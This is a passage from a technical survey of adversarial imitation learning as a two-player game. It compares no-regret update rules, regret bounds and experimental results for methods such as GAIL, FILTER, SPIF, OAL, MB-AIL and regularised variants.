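- Training must come close to the best discriminator for the pool.
- The penalty must have the right weight. Averaging over t rounds divides the total score by t, so the weight on the penalty should shrink as 1/√t to match FTRL with its usual step size.

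A few gradient steps on the newest trajectories approximate OGD instead. If the reward is w·φ and the payoff is the imitation gap, the gradient is exactly μ_E − μ(πₜ). GAIL's logarithms change this slightly. If w·φ is the log-odds that a state and action came from the expert, the gradient is

E_πE[D·φ] − E_π[(1 − D)·φ].

At the start, the discriminator's output D is ½ everywhere, so the step is half the usual one. Later, examples the discriminator already classifies confidently contribute less to the step. The objective is still concave in the weights w, so online gradient descent (OGD) keeps a regret bound, but the bound applies to the classification score, not the imitation gap. In a deep network, earlier rounds affect the discriminator only through its current weights, and later steps can overwrite that effect.

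With kernels, the two approaches can produce the same reward up to a constant factor. In AdRIL (adversarial reward-moment imitation learning), from the 2021 paper, each gradient step adds a bump to the reward function at every expert data point and subtracts one at every point the learner has just visited. After k steps of constant size, the result is k times the reward obtained by averaging over all k rounds. Swamy and colleagues say that this factor does not affect the optimal policy. That is true for a planner that maximises reward alone, but AdRIL's learner also has an entropy bonus, so multiplying its reward by k has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing its temperature by k.

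AdRIL beat GAIL on every continuous-control task tested, over five runs, but the two methods also use different payoffs, so this does not show that training on all past data is better. AdRIL also avoided the collapse in performance seen with SQIL, which fixes the reward at 1 on expert data and 0 elsewhere. This is some evidence for updating the reward.

### When both players take small steps

Best-responding players can jump between extremes, while players who take small steps can circle. In the two-road game, let x be the amount by which the learner's chance of going left exceeds the expert's 0.5, and let d be the reward weight on the left road minus the weight on the right. The gap is −dx. If both players take gradient steps at the same time,

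dₜ₊₁ = dₜ − ηxₜ and xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ηdₜ.

The equilibrium is x = d = 0. When the learner goes left too often, d falls below zero, and the learner shifts to the right. But d is still negative when x reaches zero, so the learner overshoots and the pattern repeats in the other direction. Each round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²), so the players spiral outwards.

GAIL updates the discriminator first, then updates the policy using the discriminator's new output. If the updates alternate like this, x² + d² − ηxd stays constant, so the two players cycle without diverging or converging.

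Optimistic updates damp the circling. Each player replaces its latest gradient g with 2g − g′, where g′ is the gradient from the round before. This amounts to a forecast that the gradient will change again by as much as it just did:

dₜ₊₁ = dₜ − η(2xₜ − xₜ₋₁) and xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η(2dₜ − dₜ₋₁).

The table gives the distance from equilibrium, √(x² + d²), when the players start at x = 0.1 and d = 0 with η = 0.3. The optimistic method takes an ordinary first step.

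| After round | Simultaneous | Taking turns | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.154 | 0.102 | 0.066 |
| 20 | 0.237 | 0.104 | 0.039 |
| 30 | 0.364 | 0.106 | 0.023 |

When the players take turns, the distance never exceeds 0.109. In this game, a step size above about 0.58 makes the optimistic players diverge.

Circling is consistent with the regret guarantees. When the players take turns, x is positive about half the time and negative the other half, so the average policy stays close to the expert's. The problem is the last policy, which people usually keep after training a network.

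### The FILTER experiments

In 2023, Swamy and colleagues built FILTER (fast inverted loop training via expert resets), a method that starts some episodes in states from the demonstrations. They tested two ways of training its discriminator. The best-response version compares the expert with the current policy, and the no-regret version with all past policies.

In both versions the policy player follows a no-regret rule, so the discriminator can best-respond. For the variant that always starts from the expert's states, the paper bounds the final loss by εT² with a best-response discriminator and by (ε + δ)T² with a no-regret one, where ε and δ are the average regrets of the policy and the discriminator. The second bound is larger because the no-regret discriminator's reward is not fitted to the current policy.

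The tests used five tasks. Three were walking and running tasks in the PyBullet simulator, with 25 demonstrations each. Behavioural cloning could match the expert on these, so the researchers made them harder by sometimes replacing the chosen action with a random one. The other two were large mazes for a simulated ant, with demonstrations from an existing dataset and no added noise.

Over ten random seeds, the two discriminators performed comparably, and both versions of FILTER found strong policies faster than the baseline on four of the five tasks. Swamy and colleagues recommended trying both. At the time, they knew of no method that had done better on the mazes without using reward information.

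FILTER's advantage over the baseline shows the value of expert resets, since the baseline was the no-regret version without them. Comparing the two discriminators comes closer to testing the outer-loop rule, but it is not a clean test either. Both players used Optimistic Adam, which adds the forecast above to the usual Adam step, and the policy improved gradually instead of best-responding. Both discriminators were networks trained by gradient steps, so neither was an exact best response or an exact FTRL update.

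The baseline was also much stronger than the original GAIL. It used the linear payoff, newer policy optimisers, and a gradient penalty that stops the discriminator's output from changing too sharply.

Swamy and colleagues also compared giving the discriminator whole trajectories with giving it only the part after a reset. If the rewards at different steps are independent and an episode has 1,000 steps, their formulas give about 500 times less variance for whole trajectories. They used whole trajectories throughout, and these also worked better in practice.

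### Mirror descent towards an uncertain expert

With few demonstrations, a discriminator gives an unreliable picture of the expert, and the picture changes during training. Han, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation via Mirror Descent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore move the reward only part of the way towards each new estimate. If π̂ₜ is the current estimate of the expert's policy and πₜ is the learner's policy, the next target in each state is the policy π that minimises

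ηₜD(π, π̂ₜ) + (1 − ηₜ)D(π, πₜ),

where D is a Bregman divergence. When D is the KL divergence, the solution is

πₜ₊₁(a | s) ∝ π̂ₜ(a | s)^ηₜ · πₜ(a | s)^(1 − ηₜ),

and the new reward is ln πₜ₊₁(a | s). A learner that maximises this reward plus an entropy bonus, at temperature 1, reproduces the target. In the two-road game, if the estimate goes left 70 per cent of the time, the learner goes left 50 per cent of the time and ηₜ = 0.5, the target goes left 60 per cent of the time.

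The step size ηₜ determines how much of the history the reward retains. Taking logarithms shows that ηₜ = 1/t gives every past estimate equal weight, provided that the learner reaches each target. Follow-the-leader would choose the same weighting if each round's loss were the divergence from that round's estimate. With a constant ηₜ, the influence of older estimates fades geometrically.

Han and colleagues state a regret bound of order 1/N after N rounds for suitable step sizes. The square-root limit for linear scores does not apply because the divergence has curvature. We would also expect this rate from averaging noisy estimates, since the squared error of an average of N independent estimates falls as 1/N.

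In a small test with Gaussian policies, large steps made faster progress at first, but with small enough steps the learner eventually came closer to the expert than the estimates it was learning from were. On simulated robots in MuJoCo, the full method, MD-AIRL, beat the earlier RAIRL (regularized adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) in 30 of 32 configurations. RAIRL also uses Bregman divergences but targets the current estimate directly. The results support moving the reward gradually, but the experiments did not include a comparison of mirror descent with OGD or FTRL.

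### Language models against their own earlier answers

A language model can learn from demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses. Self-play fine-tuning adds the model's own responses to the same prompts and trains it to prefer the demonstrated ones. After each round, the improved model generates new responses to compare with the demonstrations.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, treat this as an imitation game. They count a whole response y to a prompt x as one action, so there are no transitions between states. The best-known method is SPIN, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024. If its optimisation is exact, each round gives

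πₖ₊₁ ∝ πₖ^(1 − 1/β) · π_E^(1/β).

This is the KL version of Han and colleagues' update with a perfect estimate of the expert and a step size of 1/β. Li and colleagues prove that, when β is at least 1, the KL divergence from the expert to the model is multiplied by at most 1 − 1/β in each round.

Their general algorithm has two steps per round:

1. The reward player picks the rₖ that maximises E_πE[r] − E_πₖ[r] − ψ(r) − ζD(r, rₖ₋₁).
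2. The language model becomes the πₖ₊₁ that maximises E_π[rₖ] − β·KL(π ‖ πₖ).

The first step is online mirror descent with an extra penalty ψ on the reward. The second step multiplies the probability of each response by exp(rₖ(x, y)/β) and renormalises, which is the multiplicative-weights update over responses.

Suppose rewards lie between −R and R, and the allowed classes contain the true reward and the expert's policy. After N rounds, Li and colleagues bound the duality gap of the average reward and average policy by order

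(D + B)R²/√N.

D bounds the KL divergence between policies, and BR² bounds the Bregman divergence between rewards. Li and colleagues argue that bounded rewards are an advantage because a smaller R gives a tighter bound. The reward must be bounded, but part of this advantage is only a change of units, because halving every reward also halves the duality gap. The factor R² comes from their choice of step sizes. With the best step sizes, the bound would be proportional to R, so shrinking the rewards would not tighten it relative to their scale.

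The theorem also doesn't show that the mirror-descent term helps. In step 1, the reward player already knows πₖ, so it could best-respond and have no regret. The guarantee would therefore hold with ζ = 0, so evidence for the extra term has to come from experiments.

### One network as both players

In practice, Li and colleagues let the new model define the reward instead of training a separate reward network. Step 2 implies that the reward equals β·ln(π/πₖ) plus a constant for each prompt, and they drop the constant. Their method, SPIF (self-play imitation fine-tuning), uses a squared loss to push this reward towards 1/c on demonstrated responses and −1/c on the model's own.

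Without the mirror-descent term, and if the reward could take any value, the best reward would be

r(x, y) = (1/c)·(π_E(y | x) − πₖ(y | x)) / (π_E(y | x) + πₖ(y | x)).

SPIF gives a response that is four times as likely under the expert a reward of 0.6/c. Its rewards cannot exceed 1/c, while SPIN's have no such limit. In training, SPIN's gradient norm began near 10,000 and fell to about 0.0001, while SPIF's mostly stayed between 10 and 100.

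SPIF also penalises the square of ln(π/πₖ), which Li and colleagues describe as the mirror-descent term. This keeps the new model close to the last one. But under their definition of the reward, the term measures the new reward's distance from zero rather than from the previous reward, so it is not literally mirror descent on the reward. The theorem for convex reward classes does not cover this version, because the reward is now a function of the language model's weights.

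The main test used 50,000 examples from the UltraChat dataset and three rounds of self-play. From the second round on, each model trained on data from the two latest rounds, a compromise between using only the newest data and using data from every round. The table shows the average of the published scores on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. SPACE is a more recent variant of SPIN, and the supervised column shows the results of ordinary training on the demonstrations.

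| Model | Before | Supervised | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 74.0 |

SPIF has the highest average for each model, but its lead over SPACE is at most one point. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it raised Qwen3-4B's score from 84.9 to 88.6 per cent, compared with 87.2 for SPACE.

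Removing the penalty on ln(π/πₖ) lowered the four-benchmark average for Qwen3-4B from 66.7 to 66.0, so most of SPIF's advantage over SPIN remains without this term. About three quarters of the drop came from HellaSwag. In a six-round run, performance levelled off after the third round, as we would expect from a method that imitates a fixed set of responses.

These short runs provide little evidence about the 1/√N rate. In addition, the bound applies to the average policy, while the experiments evaluate the last model, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

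Li and colleagues fit several methods that learn from preferences into the same framework. These methods replace the demonstrations with a model that judges which of two responses is better. One of them, ONPO, uses optimistic mirror descent and improves the bound on the duality gap from order 1/√N to order 1/N. Li and colleagues say that their own algorithm could achieve the same rate with an additional policy player and the same assumption about the forecast, but they do not test this version in their experiments.

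## When the environment must be explored as well

MWAL, the projection algorithm and ApproPO all assume that the learner can find a near-optimal policy for each new reward. This requires either known transition probabilities or a long search in every round. A robot in an unfamiliar building may have neither a map nor time for a search, so it has to discover how the environment works while it learns to imitate.

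The methods below run one online episode per round. The environment is still unknown, so the policy player cannot yet compute a best response and has regret of its own. In this section, N is the number of rounds, and therefore of online episodes, m is the number of demonstrations, T is the number of steps per episode, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions.

### Three sources of error

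Let ℓ̂ be the imitation gap computed from the demonstrations, and let e be its largest error for any reward r in the class. Then

1. max over r of Σₜ ℓ(r, πₜ) ≤ max over r of Σₜ ℓ̂(r, πₜ) + Ne
2. = Σₜ ℓ̂(rₜ, πₜ) + reward regret + Ne
3. ≤ Σₜ ℓ(rₜ, πₜ) + reward regret + 2Ne
4. ≤ policy regret + reward regret + 2Ne

Line 1 replaces the real expert with the demonstrations and line 3 switches back, so e is added twice. Line 4 holds because, over the rewards played, the expert's advantage over the learner is at most that of the best fixed policy. Dividing by N shows that the mixture's worst-case gap is at most the sum of the two average regrets, as in the earlier theorem, plus 2e.

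Shani and colleagues prove this inequality for their algorithm, Online Apprenticeship Learning (OAL). The left side also measures how much worse the learner performs than the expert while it is learning, which matters if its mistakes have real consequences.

### Online Apprenticeship Learning

OAL allows any reward between 0 and 1 for each state, action and time step. Shani and colleagues write it with costs; in terms of rewards, each round goes as follows:

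1. Run πₜ for one episode.
2. Using transition probabilities estimated from earlier episodes, compute d̂ₜ, the probability that πₜ reaches each state and takes each action at each step.
3. Compute Qₜ, the policy's action values under the current reward plus a bonus for actions the learner has rarely tried.
4. Update the policy: πₜ₊₁(a | s) ∝ πₜ(a | s)·exp(η Qₜ(s, a)).
5. Update the reward: rₜ₊₁ = rₜ + η′(d̂_E − d̂ₜ), with every entry clipped to between 0 and 1.

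The policy player runs multiplicative weights over the actions in each state, and the reward player runs online gradient descent (OGD). Both updates are forms of mirror descent. Neither player solves a planning problem, because step 3 only evaluates the current policy.

The bonus makes the learner optimistic about unfamiliar actions. If the optimism is justified, the learner earns a high reward; if not, trying the action supplies the data that corrects the estimate. With high probability, the total worst-case gap over N episodes is at most of order

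√(T⁴S²AN) + N√(T³SA/m).

The first term covers both players' regret, including the cost of learning the transitions. The second is the error from finite demonstrations, which grows in proportion to N because running more episodes does not improve the demonstrations. Ignoring constants, the two terms are equal when N = TSm. With 100 states and 20 steps, that is 2,000 episodes per demonstration, and more episodes than this barely reduce the average gap.

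### Which part dominates

*Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the two players' shares of OAL's bound by assuming that the learner can compute its action values exactly. The table combines the paper's figures with the full bound, for 100 states, four actions and 20 steps. The last column shows what each part alone would require for a gap of 1, out of a possible 20, ignoring constants and logarithms of the confidence level.

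| Source of error | Share of the average gap | Needed for a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward player's rule | T√(SA/N) | 160,000 episodes |
| Policy player's rule | T²√(ln A / N) | 222,000 episodes |
| Learning the transitions | T²S√(A/N) | 6.4 billion episodes |
| Finite demonstrations | T√(TSA/m) | 3.2 million demonstrations |

Real problems usually need far less than these worst-case guarantees suggest, but the proportions are informative. The reward player's regret would have to be 200 times larger to match the contribution from exploration.

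Changing the reward player's update rule makes very little difference here. The allowed rewards form a cube, and OGD started from its centre has regret of at most T√(SAN/2). Multiplicative weights can handle a cube by treating each entry r as a pair of weights, r and 1 − r. The argument used earlier for the simplex then gives a bound of T√(SAN ln 2), which is 18 per cent larger. Neither rule removes the error in d̂ₜ, which comes from the estimated transitions.

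An imitator's need to explore is less obvious, since the expert has already shown where to go. In 2005 Abbeel and Ng argued that exploration is unnecessary, but their guarantee requires on the order of 1/ε³ demonstrations. Shani and colleagues ran OAL with and without the exploration bonus on a small problem, averaging over 400 random seeds. The bonus lowered regret for every number of demonstrations tested, even when they used the demonstrations to initialise the transition estimates.

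They also built a version for simulated robots, with ten demonstrations per task and either linear or neural-network rewards. Both did at least as well as GAIL, and the linear rewards did almost as well as the network. Linear rewards keep the reward player's problem convex, so this is some evidence that the convexity assumption need not reduce performance much.

### One trajectory as the score

Large problems rule out a table with an entry for every state and action. In *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead assume a class of reward functions and a class of action-value functions. Their method is OPT-AIL (optimization-based adversarial imitation learning).

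The reward player scores a candidate reward r by the average total of r along the demonstrations, minus the total along the learner's latest trajectory. It uses this noisy but unbiased estimate of the imitation gap instead of estimating the learner's whole distribution over states. Any no-regret rule can then choose the next reward from all past scores.

Xu and colleagues suggest OGD for convex classes and follow-the-perturbed-leader for others. The latter adds random noise to each candidate's total score and picks the candidate with the best noisy total. Average regret falls as 1/√N with both methods. The noise removes the need for convexity, but the method still requires finding the best candidate under the noisy total, which gradient training of a neural network doesn't guarantee.

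The policy player looks for an action-value function Q that minimises

(squared Bellman error of Q) − λ·(highest value of Q at the start),

and then takes the action with the highest value in each state. Bellman error is the mismatch between Q at one step and the current reward plus the best value of Q at the next step. Subtracting the second term favours the most optimistic of the functions that fit the data, so it does the work of OAL's bonus without counting visits to states.

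The guarantee for OPT-AIL requires a number of episodes of order

(T⁴d·ln(QR) + T²)/ε²,

where ε is the gap, R and Q measure the sizes of the two classes, and d measures how hard the problem is to explore. The separate T² is what a reward player with average regret T/√N would need. The other term is larger by a factor of at least T² in any problem that isn't trivial, so exploration dominates here too.

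### When the reward rule becomes the bottleneck

In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) have the learner build an explicit model of the environment. Their algorithm, MB-AIL, starts with a class of transition models and keeps those whose likelihood on the data so far is close to the highest. In each round, it picks the remaining model and the policy that together give the highest predicted value under the current reward. The reward player uses the same single-trajectory scores as OPT-AIL and updates the reward with follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL).

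Suppose that an episode's total reward is at most 1, and let P and R be the sizes of the model and reward classes. Up to logarithmic factors, the mixture's worst-case gap is at most

√(σ²(d ln P + ln R)/N) + (d ln P + ln R)/N + √(σ_E² ln R / m) + (ln R)/m + 1/√N.

Here σ² is the largest variance of the total reward under any policy the planner might choose, and σ_E² is the corresponding variance for the expert. Such bounds are called second-order because they depend on a variance. The episode length appears only in logarithms.

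If the environment and all the policies are deterministic, both variances are zero, and every term except the last, FTRL's regret, falls as 1/N or 1/m. Li and colleagues therefore still need order 1/ε² episodes in this case, and get 1/ε only by leaving the reward player's error out of the target.

The last term also looks too small, because it does not depend on the size of the reward class, and no update rule can avoid that dependence against an arbitrary opponent. With R candidate rewards, the bound for multiplicative weights is √(2 ln R / N). In a deterministic environment with ε = 0.01, ln R = 10 and d ln P = 40, ignoring constants, learning the model and the rewards takes about 5,000 episodes, while bringing the regret bound down to 0.01 takes 200,000.

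The reward player's update rule can therefore determine the leading term when there is little randomness. Replacing FTRL with OGD or multiplicative weights still leaves the rate at 1/√N, but it changes the constant on that term. A poor match between the rule and the reward class, which is harmless in OAL, could then multiply the number of episodes needed.

### What any algorithm must pay

Li and colleagues also construct a family of problems on which every imitation algorithm needs at least order

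σ²/ε² demonstrations and σ²(ln P)²e^(−m)/ε² online episodes.

They conclude that MB-AIL's use of online episodes is optimal, up to logarithmic factors, when demonstrations are scarce. However, the theorem covers only ε below 1/192, so with σ² = 0.01 the first bound already requires about 369 demonstrations, ignoring constants. At m = 369, the factor e^(−m) makes the second bound negligible. The result therefore supports the need for demonstrations more strongly than the need for exploration.

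In experiments on three simulated robots, Li and colleagues gave each method 64 demonstrations and averaged returns over three seeds.

| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 |

MB-AIL reached its best performance after 60,000 to 120,000 steps in the environment, while OPT-AIL took 210,000 to 320,000. The two methods set up the reward step in nearly the same way, so MB-AIL's learned model is the more likely reason for the difference. GAIL scored low on the humanoid, in contrast to Ho and Ermon's original result. Shani and colleagues saw a similar drop and attributed it to their use of fewer interactions and demonstrations.

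### Demonstrations and episodes compared

The next table gives the requirements for a gap of ε, now measured as a fraction of the largest possible total reward. It omits terms that matter only when ε is large or the variance is near zero, and all logarithmic factors except those in the class sizes. Π is the size of the policy class.

| Method | Setting | Demonstrations | Online episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
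| Cloning | Deterministic expert | ln Π / ε | 0 |
| Cloning | Any expert | σ_E² ln Π / ε² | 0 |
| MB-TAIL | Table of states, deterministic expert | √T·S/ε | TS²A/ε² |
| OAL | Table of states | TSA/ε² | T²S²A/ε² |
| OGAP | Linear in d features | Td²/ε² | T²d³/ε² |
| OPT-AIL | General classes | ln R / ε² | T²d ln(QR)/ε² |
| MB-AIL | General classes | σ_E² ln R / ε² | (1 + σ²(d ln P + ln R))/ε² |

The OGAP row follows from the regret bound in *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Like OAL's bound, it has one term that grows as √N and another that grows as N/√m. MB-TAIL, an earlier tabular method, lowers the number of demonstrations to order 1/ε because it estimates the expert's distribution more carefully, not because of its update rule. Xu and colleagues' 2024 paper lists S/ε² demonstrations for OAL,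 which is fewer than Shani and colleagues' own theorem gives.

Every method that explores needs order 1/ε² episodes in the worst case, whichever rule its reward player uses. The rows differ because the methods address different classes of environments, explore in different ways and estimate the expert differently. Adding a quadratic penalty on the reward and a KL penalty on the policy changes the game and allows order 1/ε for both columns, as the next section explains.

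### A better starting point

The regret bound for mirror descent contains the distance from the starting point to the best fixed choice, so a good first guess should save rounds. The 2026 paper by Xu and colleagues works this out for a policy player that updates multiplicatively, as in OAL, with exact action values. Its average regret against the expert is at most

D/(ηN) + ηT³/2,

where D is the KL divergence from the expert's action probabilities to the starting policy's, added up over an episode. With the best η this is √(2DT³/N), so the number of rounds needed is proportional to D. A uniform starting policy with four actions has a divergence of up to ln 4, or 1.39, per step. If behavioural cloning lowers that to 0.05, the same guarantee takes 28 times fewer rounds.

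How much cloning lowers D depends on the demonstrations. The paper bounds D by a multiple of TSA/m, but the constants are large. With S = 100 states, A = 4 actions, T = 20 steps and 95 per cent confidence, the bound improves on a uniform start only when m, the number of demonstrations, exceeds about 13 million.

In practice, starting from a cloned policy alone helps little. Xu and colleagues compared it with no pretraining on eight simulated control tasks and found similar learning speeds. They blame the reward, which starts out random and can spoil a good policy before it improves. Their method, CoPT-AIL, therefore sets the first reward from the cloned policy as well:

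r₁(s, a) = ln π_BC(a | s).

This works because of the soft response described earlier. If the expert maximises the true reward r\* plus an entropy bonus at temperature 1, then

ln π_E(a | s) = r\*(s, a) − V(s) + E[V(next state)].

The values V cancel along a trajectory, except for the value of the starting state, which no policy can affect. The gap between any two policies is therefore the same under ln π_E as under r\*. The reward ln π_BC approximates ln π_E.

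In the theorem, the reward player sees each new policy before it chooses the next reward, and it best-responds. It therefore has no regret after the first round, and the starting reward contributes only

(1/N)·[ℓ(r\*, π₁) − ℓ(r₁, π₁)].

With rewards between 0 and 1, this is at most 2T/N. Xu and colleagues call it the dominant error, but it shrinks faster than the policy player's regret, so in their bound it can dominate only very early in training.

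The experiments favour reward pretraining more than this small term suggests. Over three seeds, CoPT-AIL learned faster and more steadily than the version with only a cloned policy, probably because the practical version updates a reward network by small gradient steps. Such a reward player has its own distance term and may need many rounds to recover from a bad start.

### When interaction is worth its cost

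One method in the table needs no online episodes. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Benefits of Regularization* that the success of cloning shows imitation does not always require interaction.

Li and colleagues' comparison suggests that exploring helps when the reward is much simpler than the policy, because cloning needs demonstrations in proportion to ln Π and MB-AIL in proportion to ln R. In their Walker2d test, halving the width of the reward network lowered the return only from 4,170 to 4,110, while cutting the policy network from 1,024 units per layer to 256 lowered it to 705. Cloning has the advantage when a deterministic expert acts in a random environment. It only has to copy actions, so it needs on the order of 1/ε demonstrations, whereas MB-AIL needs on the order of 1/ε² because it compares total rewards, which vary by chance.

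*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) studies a stronger kind of interaction, in which the expert also says what it would do in states the learner visits. It constructs two-step problems in which the learner knows the true reward exactly, so the reward player has only one option and no regret under any update rule. Yet every algorithm needs at least order S/ε rounds, because the learner still doesn't know which actions lead to the rewarding states.

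The expert's action-value function does contain that information. If the learner has a small class of functions that includes it, Viano and colleagues' algorithm, OVI, succeeds with a number of expert queries that depends on the logarithm of the size of the class. Methods without queries cannot match this in general. In another two-step family, any method that uses only recordings needs order S/ε of them, even when the class contains two functions.

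They tested OVI in four simple control environments, with an expert network 64 units wide and learners between 2 and 64 units wide. At full width, cloning did well, and so did DAgger, which trains a policy on the actions the expert would take in states the learner visits. Both got worse as the learner's network shrank, and OVI did best at every width over 50 seeds.

In OVI the policy player runs multiplicative weights and the value player best-responds. For classes that are not convex, this takes order 1/ε⁴ expert queries and the same order of learner trajectories. Viano and colleagues also analyse a version in which the value player runs the no-regret rule and the policy player best-responds. This version needs only order 1/ε² of each, but it has to break the class of value functions into a finite list, which is impractical for neural networks.

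## A quadratic penalty on the reward

The exploring methods in the last comparison all need order 1/ε² episodes in the worst case, partly because their reward player faces linear payoffs, for which no update rule can guarantee regret below order √N. Zhou and colleagues instead change the game by penalising the reward player for large rewards and the learner for deviating from a reference policy. They prove that order 1/ε episodes and order 1/ε demonstrations are then enough. In their result, ε measures error in the penalised game, not the plain imitation gap.

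### Why curvature changes the rate

Suppose the reward player's payoff in round t is

fₜ(w) = w·gₜ − (α/2)‖w‖²,

the imitation gap less a quadratic charge of strength α. This function lies below each of its tangents by an amount that grows with the square of the distance. If ∇ₜ is its gradient at wₜ, then for any fixed reward u

fₜ(u) − fₜ(wₜ) ≤ ∇ₜ·(u − wₜ) − (α/2)‖u − wₜ‖².

For linear payoffs the last term is missing. To use it, run online gradient descent (OGD) with step size 1/(αt) in round t. The inequality behind the earlier OGD bound becomes

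∇ₜ·(u − wₜ) ≤ (αt/2)(‖u − wₜ‖² − ‖u − wₜ₊₁‖²) + G²/(2αt),

where G is the largest length of any gradient. Now add up the rounds and collect the terms in ‖u − wₜ‖². Round t contributes αt/2, the round before contributes −α(t − 1)/2, and the curvature contributes −α/2. These sum to zero, which leaves

Regret(N) ≤ (G²/2α)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) ≤ G²(1 + ln N)/(2α).

With linear payoffs, the same fast-shrinking steps would leave an uncancelled term of α/2 times a squared distance in every round. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) stresses that only the step size has to change. Another textbook, *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), lists (ln N)/α as the lower bound too, so no other rule does better by more than a constant factor. McMahan derives the same bound for follow-the-leader, which explains why it works on the squared distance in the projection algorithm.

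For rewards in the unit ball and score vectors of length at most 1, the linear bound on average regret is 0.01 after 10,000 rounds. A quadratic penalty with α = 1 adds to the gradient, so G can reach 2, but the bound falls to 0.002. After a million rounds, the bound is 0.001 without the penalty and 0.00003 with it.

### The penalised game

Zhou and colleagues call their algorithm Dually Regularized AIL, where AIL stands for adversarial imitation learning. As before, N is the number of online episodes, m the number of demonstrations and T the number of steps per episode. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the payoff is

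L(π, r) = J_β(π_E, r) − J_β(π, r) − (α/2)·Σ [ω·E_E(r²) + (1 − ω)·E_π(r²)].

The sum runs over the steps of an episode. E_E and E_π are averages over the states and actions of the expert and the learner, and ω, between 0 and 1, sets how the penalty is split between them. J_β is a policy's expected total reward minus β times the KL divergence of its actions from those of a reference policy. If the reference is uniform, the KL term is an entropy bonus up to a constant. The reference can also be a policy cloned from the demonstrations.

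The quadratic charge applies only where the expert or the learner goes. If d_E and d_π are their visit probabilities for some state and action, and ω = ½, the best reward there is

r = (2/α)·(d_E − d_π)/(d_E + d_π),

cut off at −1 and 1. This is SPIF's formula again. In the two-road game, suppose the expert goes left 70 per cent of the time and the learner 50 per cent. With α = 1, the best reward is 0.33 for left and −0.5 for right, whereas an unpenalised reward player would announce 1 and −1.

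Because part of the charge depends on where the learner goes, it also changes the learner's problem. For a fixed r, the learner should maximise

u = r + (α/2)(1 − ω)r²

plus its KL term. With α = 1 and ω = ½, a reward of −1 counts as −0.75 and a reward of 1 counts as 1.25.

### A distance built from the data

A penalty weighted by visits has no curvature in places that nobody visits, so the proof above does not apply directly. As *Logarithmic Regret for Online Gradient Descent Beyond Strong Convexity* (2018) points out, squared error in linear regression similarly curves only on the subspace that the data span. One known remedy is to use the data to define distance, as the online Newton step in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* does with all past gradients. For losses that curve only along their own gradient, this method has regret of order k ln N, where k is the number of weights.

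Zhou and colleagues use online mirror descent (OMD) with a distance of this kind:

rₜ₊₁ = the r in the class that maximises ĝₜ·r − (αρ/2)‖r − rₜ‖²ₜ.

Here ĝₜ is the gradient of the penalised payoff, computed from the demonstrations and the learner's latest trajectory, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. For any function f, the squared length ‖f‖²ₜ is

- ωt times the average total of f² along a demonstration, plus
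- 1 − ω times the total of f² along all t of the learner's trajectories.

If the reward is a table, each entry has its own step size, which shrinks as data on that entry accumulate. For example, suppose an entry is 0 at round 100, with α = 1 and ω = ρ = ½. If 10 per cent of the demonstrations contain that state-action pair, and so do ten of the learner's 100 trajectories, including the latest, the gradient is −0.9. The update divides it by 5, so the reward falls by 0.18. If instead the learner has just visited this pair for the first time and the expert never visits it, the gradient is −1 and the divisor is 0.25, so the reward drops to its minimum of −1.

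### How half the curvature cancels the noise

The regret of the whole procedure is at most the sum of two errors:

- The reward-learning error is the amount by which the best fixed reward would have outscored the rewards played.
- The planning error is the amount by which each policy fell short of the best policy for its reward, added up over the episodes.

The first is difficult because the reward player never observes the true payoff. It observes the same m demonstrations every round and a single trajectory from each policy. With linear payoffs, this sampling noise alone can add order √N to the regret.

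Let E be the total squared difference between the rewards played and a fixed comparison reward, measured on the data. Curvature lowers the regret by (α/2)E. In each round, the distance defined by the data grows by exactly that round's term in E, so the cancellation in the OGD proof uses a fraction ρ of the curvature. The theorem sets ρ = ½, which leaves (α/4)E unused.

The noise depends on E as well. If the reward played and the comparison reward agree on nearly all the data, sampling errors affect both equally and cancel. The noise therefore has a typical size of c√E, where c depends on the size of the reward class and the confidence level. Whatever E is,

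c√E − (α/4)E ≤ c²/α,

so the learner's sampling noise adds only a constant to the regret, however long the game runs. The choice of one half is not critical. The two parts of the bound carry factors of 1/ρ and 1/(1 − ρ), so ρ = 0.9 raises their sum from 4 to about 11.

The demonstrations need more care because their errors recur in every round and every rₜ already depends on the demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues therefore first prove a noise bound for all pairs of rewards on a fine grid, then substitute rₜ for one reward in the pair. The resulting error scales as N/m in total, or 1/m per round.

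### Planning with squared errors

The learner estimates action values Q̂ by regression on all its past transitions, adds a bonus for unfamiliar actions, and plays

πₜ(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s)·exp(Q̂(s, a)/β).

Without the KL penalty, overestimating an action's value by e can cause a loss of e. The penalty makes the policy change smoothly with the values, and the loss is then at most the average of e²/(2β). If e falls as 1/√t, the errors add up to about 198 over 10,000 rounds, but with β = 1 the halved squares add up to only 4.9. The average loss per round falls from 0.02 to 0.0005. Zhou and colleagues adapt this argument from Zhao and colleagues' work on KL-regularised reinforcement learning with a fixed reward, and extend it to rewards that change every round.

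### The guarantee

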